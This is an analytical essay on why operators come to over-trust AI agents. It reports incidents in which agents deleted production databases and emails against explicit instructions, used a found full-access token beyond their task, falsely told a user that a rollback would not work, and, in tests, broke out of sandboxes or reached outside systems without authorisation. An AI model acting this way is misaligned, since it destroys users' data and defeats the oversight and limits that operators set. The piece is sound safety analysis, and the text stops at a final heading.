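Anthropic's search for security incidents in its own tests shows that a safety record depends on which runs are checked and how well incidents are detected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic later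 found a fourth case among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious.

Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, which is over 2,500 times as high, although both rates describe much the same events. The larger search is good evidence that such incidents were not widespread, but most of its transcripts had little bearing on what a model does when it unexpectedly has internet access. All four cases came from tests built by one partner, whose misconfigured system gave the models internet access after they were told they had none. For an operator with a similar misconfiguration, even one in 47,000 could be far too low.

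### Telling a careful set-up from a careless one

Operators may care less about the exact failure rate than about whether their precautions are any good. Suppose a careful set-up causes serious harm in 0.1% of relevant runs and a careless one in 1%. The careful set-up has a 90.5% chance of completing 100 runs safely (0.999¹⁰⁰), and the careless one has a 36.6% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). A record of 100 safe runs therefore favours the careful set-up by only about 2.5 to 1 (90.5/36.6), even though the careless one is ten times as dangerous.

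| Safe runs | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Odds favouring careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 1.05 to 1 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 200 | 81.9% | 13.4% | 6.1 to 1 |
| 500 | 60.6% | 0.7% | 92 to 1 |

These odds must be combined with the share of set-ups that are careful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 set-ups are careful and 900 are careless. After 100 runs each, about 90 of the careful ones and 329 of the careless ones will have clean records, so an operator with a clean record has only about a 22% chance of having a careful set-up. If half of all set-ups were careful, the chance would be 71%.

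Leaving out that starting figure is the base-rate fallacy. In *Bayesian reasoning in avalanche terrain*, Ebert (2019) uses this fallacy to argue for a Bayesian approach to avalanche decisions, and considers the challenges this approach poses for teachers. Operators have to guess the starting figure, because nobody has counted how many agent set-ups are careful. They can do better by checking directly for precautions, for instance by testing whether the agent's password allows it to delete anything.

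The table also shows that 500 relevant runs provide strong evidence. A company can produce that many in an afternoon on copies of its systems, while a skier might need several lifetimes to collect a comparable record. But test runs on copies are only useful if they resemble the real work and the agent behaves the same way in both.

### When the hazard changes

All of this arithmetic assumes that *p* stays the same, but a new model, a new tool or a different task can suddenly change it.

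Anthropic measured one such change using sandboxes, isolated environments that limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). An operator who judged Mythos 5.2 by Mythos 5's record would have expected this behaviour about twelve times as often as it occurred.

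That mistake would mostly have wasted time. The opposite one is more dangerous. If an operator grew used to a model with a 3.1% failure rate and then switched to one with a 39% rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next five such scenarios would rise from 15% to 92%, and the operator would have no warning of this from the earlier record.

The rates also depend on what researchers count and how they build the test. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, reports misuse of credentials or files in 25.8% of tests for Mythos 5 and 0.6% to 1.6% for the latest models. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe a test in which models do routine tasks with something helpful placed just outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on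 to misbehave much less often than earlier ones. With simple changes to the set-up, models reached outside up to 96% less often, so the operator's choices can change the hazard as much as a new model does.

The tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages don't measure how often the models fail in everyday work. Mythos 5 also did badly in another unusual setting, a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

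An update can also improve one behaviour and worsen another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. But without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. A team that upgraded for the resistance to prompt injection could easily overlook the low refusal rate.

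Developers also rely partly on past records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one of several reasons to consider severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. In September, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised Anthropic's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

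A model may also behave differently in real work if it recognises when it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an Anthropic audit that looked for signs of such recognition in models' internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the reviewers found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The figures for three other recent models were 32% to 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. After a thousand clean test runs, an operator may therefore have less assurance about the next run, on a live database, than the rule of three suggests.

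### How people learn from rare events

Few operators work out an upper bound on the failure rate before they widen a permission. They go by what they have seen, and psychologists have found that people who learn from experience often give rare events too little weight.

*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared two ways of learning about a gamble. Some students read the possible results and their probabilities. Others pressed buttons on a screen to sample results for as long as they liked before making one choice that counted. One problem offered either 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble was chosen by 36% of those who read the odds and 88% of those who sampled. The students who sampled acted as if the 20% chance of getting nothing were smaller than it was.

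Part of the explanation is that participants stopped early, typically after about 15 draws across both options. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. That person may be weighing their experience sensibly but have too little of it. Operators deal with much rarer events. At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who has approved 100 relevant actions has a 90% chance of having seen no failure.

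This research may not fully apply to operators of AI agents, who learn from reading about other people's disasters as well as from their own experience. Those reports can make a rare event seem more common than it is. The experiment's stakes were also small compared with losing a database.

A record without losses may contain useful warnings in the form of near misses, events that could have caused harm but by luck did not. Suppose one near miss in ten would normally have ended in a loss. An operator who finds six near misses in 200 runs should then expect a loss in about 0.3% of runs, even though none has happened yet.

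People often treat a near miss as a success. In Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants judged a manager whose spacecraft mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in each version. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one whose mission failed. In a further experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to choose a risky option. An agent that tries to delete a production table and fails only because its password has expired has also had a near miss. Its operator can record the event as evidence that the system is safe, or as an attempted deletion that was stopped only by accident.

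Organisations can make this mistake too. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The design did not allow for hot gas damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but this had happened on several earlier flights. After each safe return, engineers and managers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and that judgment became the standard for the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the rules, but the rules had gradually come to permit damage that people had once treated as a warning.

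This resembles the drift that McCammon later described among skiers, except that at NASA the written standards changed as well. The earlier flights were also a poor guide to this launch because it took place in much colder weather than any of them. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, managers had looked for a link between temperature and seal damage only among the flights with damage. The undamaged flights had all taken place in warmer weather, and including them would have made the danger of cold much clearer.

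The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argues that companies increasingly treat the output of language models as reliable when it isn't, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. The arithmetic supports the second point, because if no attacker has planted instructions where an agent will read them, the number of relevant runs is zero and the record sets no limit on the chance that an attack will succeed. Once an attacker takes an interest, *p* changes even though the agent hasn't. However, Rehberger argues by analogy and doesn't measure how often companies make this mistake.

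### When trust is reasonable

Growing trust is a reasonable response to evidence, rather than complacency, when the record covers the action in question. An operator who has watched an agent safely clear temporary folders 3,000 times, on varied machines and with someone checking the results, can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Asking for approval on the next one would take up attention that the operator could give to a more dangerous action.

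Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance helps to separate the two cases, because it applies only when there is a deviance to normalize. People at NASA saw damage that the design was not supposed to allow, and they got used to it. An operator does something comparable by granting a standing permission because the last three attempts to touch the production database did no harm, but not by granting it after thousands of relevant runs with no sign of trouble.

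The two operators may look identical from outside, since both approve more and check less as they gain experience. Telling them apart requires knowing which actions the record covers, which model and tools produced it, and what happened to the near misses. The 3,000 cleared folders would support a standing permission for temporary folders with that model, but not for the customer database, where the operator may have a record of five deletions, or none.

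## Agents that deleted inboxes and production databases

Between July 2025 and April 2026, four operators publicly described how an agent had deleted data they needed. Three lost a live database and one lost part of an inbox. All four used their own names, and news organisations covered each case, so the details are more reliable than in most stories of this kind. The cases suggest how the avalanche traps might affect an operator. But the traps may have had little to do with the losses, because in most of the cases nobody had to approve the deletion.

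### Nine days on Replit

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tested Replit in July 2025. Replit is a platform where an agent builds an app from instructions in plain language. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts. The database was also on Replit, and the agent could change the live data while developing the app.

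Those nine days were not a safe record, since Lemkin had already complained of unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data. Tom's Hardware reports that he still seemed positive at the end of day 8, partly because of how the agent responded to ideas and how well it wrote. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, which he called a "code and action freeze". Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces his post of 18 July about getting up early the day before, excited to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". By the end of that day, Lemkin and the agent had improved the app's core pages, and then the agent deleted the production database.

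The agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. He seems to have believed this at first, although The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Lemkin later recovered the data himself.

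Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Both changes imply that the freeze had been an instruction to the agent that nothing in the software enforced. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about the agent's false statements would not have prevented the incident, but would have led him to challenge its claim about the database.

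### Summer Yue's two inboxes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email. It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

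According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said her main inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter version, which can omit details. Yue said her instruction to wait was lost this way. She had also searched the agent's files beforehand and removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

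The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue had come to trust the agent because of the weeks she spent using it on a test inbox. She called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete*.

Accounts differ on how much she lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, while TechBriefly describes more than 200 deletions. It is also unclear whether she got them back, though many mail services keep deleted messages in a bin for some weeks. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent apologised and promised it would not happen again. The promise meant little, since compaction could remove it from a later session just as easily.

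### The DataTalks.Club course platform

Three days after Yue's post, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, whose free courses have attracted more than 100,000 people. He was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed his AWS resources with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything in that list.

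The sequence below comes from Grigorev's post *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

1. Claude advised him to keep the new website in a separate Terraform project. Grigorev added it to the existing one, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. With no record of the existing system, Terraform prepared to build all of it again. The plan listed about a hundred resources, and he had expected five or six.
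3. He had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the agent was already creating resources when he noticed. He stopped it and asked why there were so many.
4. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him the list first.
5. While it worked, he copied the old state file across and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the file into the working folder, where it replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
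6. The agent proposed to finish the clean-up with "destroy", which would be simpler than deleting resources one at a time. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. The state file now described the live course platform.

The command deleted the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. The automatic backups disappeared too, because AWS deletes them along with the database. Grigorev had not known this. AWS staff found a copy that he could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. He had bought a support plan to get help quickly, which added about 10% to his bill.

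Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. By Grigorev's account, though, the missing file led only to unwanted duplicates. The production system was in danger only once the correct file was back, and at that point he believed the agent was still using the nearly empty one.

His two accounts differ on whether the agent asked before running "destroy". In the post, it announced that it would run the command and he didn't stop it, while in the interview, it asked and he thought "Let's nuke it". In both accounts, he knew which command was about to run. He blames himself for delegating Terraform commands to the agent and for relying on backups he had never fully tested. In the interview he adds that he teaches Terraform, that he knows the project well enough to change it if someone woke him at night, and that he probably still has too much confidence in his skills.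 He does not say how long the agent had worked on this system without trouble.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for a way to do this and found an API token, a string that works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single request that deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

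PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave full control of the account. Crane writes that the company would never have stored the token had anyone known this, and complains that every Railway token has such power. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

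Crane had given the agent written rules, including one against unrequested destructive commands. He later showed the rules and the session log to the software company ServiceNow, whose *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* reports that the agent did not ask for permission. Cursor can ask before each command, but users can turn this off. In a thread on its forum, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, one user describes a notification that offers to approve everything from then on and is easy to click because it can be mistaken for an announcement. Crane does not mention which setting he used or how long the agent had worked safely before.

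At first, the newest backup Crane could use was three months old, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Its dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company extended this period to deletions made by the method the agent had used.

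Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News, adding that everyone was using these tools and moving very fast. He still uses agents every day.

Much of the publicity concerned the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. ServiceNow warns that such text, written afterwards, may be unrelated to what caused the action. The warning also applies to the Replit agent, which said it had deleted Lemkin's data because it panicked. That agent was wrong about whether he could recover the data, so its account of its own motives deserves little weight.

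### Later reports with weaker evidence

Similar reports continued through 2026, but the more recent ones give too little reliable detail to analyse. In October, anonymous sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent had deleted a finished season of a reality competition weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeats the claim but notes that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and blamed "the human factor". Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treats the AI explanation as disputed, and Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports TV4's denial. The programme makers still had the raw footage, but their backup of the edited season had failed. An incident list compiled from headlines could easily attribute the deletion to an agent,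 although a person may have been responsible.

TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes a developer who reportedly lost 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the story relies on a Reddit post that is no longer online. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July, and that backups saved only part of the data. If the report is right, this loss was more lasting than those of Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane. However, a news summary can't show why the developer gave the agent so much access, which is the decision of interest here.

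### The four traps in an operator

The table classifies the four main cases by trap. "Clear" means the operator's own explanation describes the trap. "Possible" means the events fit the trap but have another plausible explanation. "Weak" means only a passing remark suggests the trap.

| Operator | Familiarity | Commitment | Social proof | Expert halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin | None | Possible | None | Possible |
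| Yue | Clear | None | None | None |
| Grigorev | Clear | Possible | None | Possible |
| Crane | None | None | Weak | Weak |

Operators fall into the familiarity trap when they trust an action because the same routine went well before, even though something important has changed. Yue is the best example, because her test inbox had given her weeks of evidence about how the agent sorted mail but probably none about how it handled a mailbox large enough to trigger compaction. She may have had no relevant runs to count under the rule of three. Grigorev knew his project thoroughly, but he was running it from a new laptop, and its state file changed twice in one evening. This resembles McCammon's finding that trained parties took on unusually high hazard on slopes they knew. Lemkin's case differs because his earlier days with the agent were full of warnings.

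Commitment would lead an operator to approve the next step because a long task is nearly finished. Grigorev wondered why he and the agent were deleting things one at a time, and accepted the command that would end the job. But he had stopped the agent earlier that evening as soon as its list looked wrong, so he was willing to change course when he saw a reason. He may have let "destroy" run simply because he was mistaken about what it would delete. Lemkin went back to Replit after it ignored several freezes, when he had already invested nine days of work and more than $600. That could also be commitment, or it could be a fair judgment that the experiment was producing good pages and was worth continuing.

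Social proof leads an operator to assume that a permission is safe because everyone grants it. Crane's case comes closest to this. He stressed that PocketOS used the best model on sale in the way the vendors recommend, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes the combination as "effectively an industry standard". But he said this after the loss, to answer critics who might say he should have bought a better model. Nothing in his account suggests that other people's habits persuaded him to leave the token in a file.

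The expert halo can apply to either the agent or the operator. Someone impressed by a model's fluent writing may trust its judgment about backups. Lemkin had praised the agent's ideas and prose, and then accepted its statement that a rollback was impossible. He made this mistake after the deletion, but he could still have lost the data if he had given up. But he had also caught the agent inventing data, so a good general impression can't be the whole explanation. Crane's remarks about the flagship model suggest a similar trust, though again he was answering critics.

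Operators may also rely on their own standing as experts. Grigorev was skilled with Terraform, but that skill did not cover what AWS does with backups or which file the agent had just unpacked. He describes his problem as overconfidence, which is close to an expert halo, except that McCammon's version involves a follower trusting a leader. The table does not list an expert halo for Yue. Most of the headlines focused on her job as a safety director, but the reasons she gave concern the test inbox and the lost instruction.

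Another reader could defend different entries, because there are no agreed measures of these traps in either operators or skiers. The clear entries also depend on explanations people gave after they knew the outcome.

### Errors at the prompt and errors in granting access

The traps are ways of reaching a bad decision, so they can explain a loss only if someone made a decision that could have prevented it. An error at the prompt occurs when an operator sees a particular action and wrongly approves it. An error in granting access occurs earlier, when someone gives the agent the access it needs to take the action, or leaves that access where the agent can find it, so the agent can act without asking.

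| Case | Did the operator allow this deletion? | What had made it possible | What would have blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No | An agent in development could change live data | Separate databases |
| Yue's inbox | No | The agent could delete mail | Read-only access |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes | One Terraform project for both sites, with prompts off | Deletion protection on the database |
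| PocketOS | No | A token with full control of the account | A token limited to the staging environment |

Only Grigorev knew the name of the destructive command when he let it run, and he got no permission prompt because he had switched prompts off. Earlier decisions about access contributed to all four losses. The gap between task and access was especially wide in Yue's case, because she had asked only for suggestions, which require permission to read mail but not to delete it.

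All four operators had also told the agent not to do what it did. Lemkin had declared a freeze and Yue had asked the agent to wait. Grigorev had told it to leave production alone, and Crane's rules prohibited destructive commands. Their shared mistake was to assume that an instruction would prevent the action. Crane now calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". The mistake is closer to a gap in knowledge about how agents work than to any of the four traps, and an operator who had resisted every trap could still have made it. The agents' behaviour matters too. Anthropic attributes the incidents in its internal log to overeager models that took initiative in ways users didn't intend.

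A prompt would have affected these cases differently. If Railway had asked Crane whether to delete the production volume, he would surely have refused, because he never wanted to delete anything. The same is true of Lemkin's database and probably of Yue's emails. A prompt that the agent could not bypass would have prevented these three deletions, provided the operator read it.

When an operator already expects to approve an action, the content of a prompt matters as much as whether it appears. Grigorev would have learned nothing new from a prompt that displayed only "terraform destroy", because he had read the agent's proposal and agreed with it. By default, Terraform lists everything it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline describes the command as auto-approved, so it ran without waiting for his confirmation. A list that included the course database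 would have contradicted his belief that only duplicates were at risk.

The traps may still have influenced the earlier decisions. Yue's trust in a familiar routine probably influenced her decision to connect her main inbox with permission to delete. Grigorev's comfort with his project may have made him more willing to switch off prompts and ignore Claude's advice about a separate project, though he says he ignored the advice to save money. In Lemkin's case, Replit had not yet separated the databases, so the platform's design mattered more than his state of mind. Nobody at PocketOS seems to have considered the token's risk, because nobody knew what it could do. This resembles Sharaf's explanation of the Castle Peak avalanche, in which the guides did not recognise the avalanche path and so had no warning to explain away.

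The two kinds of error need different remedies. At the prompt, the operator knows the exact action but may spend only seconds on it. When granting access, the operator has more time but must imagine every later use, including uses of a token that someone created for another job. The difference is much like that between judging a slope and choosing a trip at home. An over-powerful token also remains a danger during every later task until someone replaces it, whereas a careless approval affects only one action. In PocketOS's case, nobody would have had time to notice and intervene within nine seconds.

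Grigorev concludes that limiting an agent's access is more reliable than blocking particular commands. He had read on social media about an agent that, when blocked from using a deletion command, wrote a short program that did the same thing. He recommends that serious projects give the agent no way to reach production. But he runs his own platform alone and decided that separate accounts for development and production would be too much work. Instead he added deletion protection, independent backups and a separate Terraform project, and he says he accepts the remaining risk as a trade-off.

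### Three databases that came back

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all recovered their data, but none of them knew at the time that their deletions were reversible. Lemkin's recovery depended on a function that the agent said would not work. Grigorev needed a copy that AWS held but he could not see, and Crane needed backups that Railway kept for fires and hardware failures. While he waited, Grigorev thought that if the data never returned, he could rescue the current course but would lose the older ones permanently.

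These events are therefore near misses of the sort that Dillon and Tinsley studied, in which luck makes a poor decision look acceptable. An operator could conclude from all three that the hosting company will always have another copy. Grigorev drew a safer lesson. According to his post, an automated job now builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it, so he will find out within a day if his backups stop working. The agent now prepares a plan, which he reviews before running the commands himself.

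### Operators who lost nothing

One larger collection, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* from the data security vendor Cyera, covers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Even a complete collection would leave out the operators who made the same choices and lost nothing. Many people have presumably tried an agent on a test inbox, connected it to their real one and had no trouble.

Trying an agent on a test inbox first could, like keeping to familiar slopes, prevent more losses than it causes, even though both habits turn up in accident reports.

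The four operators are also unrepresentative. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane founded organisations, Yue holds a senior post at Meta, and all four could describe a technical failure to a large audience. A newcomer who lost the same data might have told a few friends, and a company that lost it permanently might have told nobody. These cases are therefore not evidence that expertise makes operators careless.

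## How users of Claude Code answer permission prompts

Usage records include operators who came to no harm, whom accounts of lost databases leave out. Anthropic can use these records to count how often Claude Code users approve a prompt, refuse one or switch prompts off. In these counts, users approve almost every prompt they see, and many arrange to see fewer. The counts don't measure whether users would notice a dangerous command, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it showed one to testers.

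### More auto-approval and more interruptions

In its February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic compared users of Claude Code by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent work without any manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

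The rise in auto-approval could reflect complacency, since an operator who has seen hundreds of sessions end well may stop checking. Anthropic favours a different explanation: experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. New users have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an unwanted action at the prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows Anthropic's interpretation that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience, rather than ceasing to oversee it.

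The interruptions are good evidence that many experienced users still watch their agents, but weaker evidence of protection against irreversible actions. The most common reason for interrupting in Anthropic's analysis was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous command was not among the five reasons Anthropic listed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Fewer may report stepping in for risky commands simply because such commands are rarer than misunderstandings.

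An interruption can also come too late, as Summer Yue's did. Stepping in only when something looks wrong works for file edits, but for a deletion without a backup, the operator has to step in before the command runs.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom take more precautions elsewhere. They compared how much autonomy developers granted in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more autonomy was associated with less review, and it was never associated with greater use of safeguards. These are developers' reports of their own habits, but they fit complacency better than the idea that experienced users deliberately replace one form of care with another.

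Other factors may explain part of the rise in auto-approval. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have wanted auto-approve from the start but taken a while to find the setting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions. The users with the most sessions may also differ from those with the fewest. Anthropic included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had completed 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have used auto-approve heavily from the start. To separate a change in habits from a difference between people, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time.

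Some of the added trust was probably deserved. When Anthropic's staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But success on programming tasks is weak evidence of how the agent will treat a production database.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic argues in the post that such a high rate suggests many users approve prompts by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

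An operator who catches dangerous commands can have almost the same approval rate as one who misses them. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that two operators each answer 1,000 prompts. Both refuse 30 harmless ones, perhaps because the agent has chosen a clumsy way to do something. The first operator also refuses the dangerous command and so approves 96.9% of prompts. The second approves it, for a rate of 97.0%. A third operator who refused only the dangerous command would approve 99.9% and, judged by approval rate alone, would look the most careless of the three.

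The increase from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. The refusal rate fell by more than half in about five months, which could reflect growing inattention, better models that propose fewer bad commands, or a change in who still uses manual approval.

Anthropic's more informative comparison is with plans, which Claude Code can present for a whole task before starting. Users reject 39% of those plans, so the same population does push back when it has something to judge. Still, users often reject a plan just to improve it, and a plan contains many more choices to disagree with than a single command does.

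What people see may also explain the difference. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed how agents ask for approval. Plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, but most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it authorises everything written in that file, which the prompt does not display.

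### The spread of standing permissions

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. A rule for Python also has practically no limits, because a Python program can delete a folder as easily as a shell command can. If both percentages refer to all users, almost everyone who has written a rule has one this broad, but if they refer only to users who have written a rule, about a quarter of all users have one.

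At some point, 62% of users had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

That last figure can serve as a rough base rate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, or 28%, the user had let the agent act without asking. If a quarter of all sessions run that way, the relative-risk formula gives about 1.1, so sessions without prompts would be only slightly more dangerous than sessions with them. The comparison is crude, because the reports cover other products too and some may not mention the setting, but it shows why 80 reports of harm without prompts are poor evidence that prompts prevent harm.

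### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

To test whether people notice dangerous permission prompts, Anthropic planted one in each session of a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

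The testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 commands that auto mode allowed. The remaining entries were calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
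| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the human tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The testers did even worse on the commands the classifier missed than on the rest. At a catch rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they stopped only 6. Chance would produce a shortfall that large less than 0.3% of the time. The commands the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognise. Because the testers and the classifier tended to make the same mistakes, the testers were less useful as a second check than they would have been if their mistakes had been different.

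Detection also fell during a session. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all prompts. The comparison is loose because the groups differ, but late in a session the testers' answers seem to have depended very little on what the prompt said, since they refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind.

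Repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures, though, because about 83% of the testers who met the dangerous command early also approved it. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

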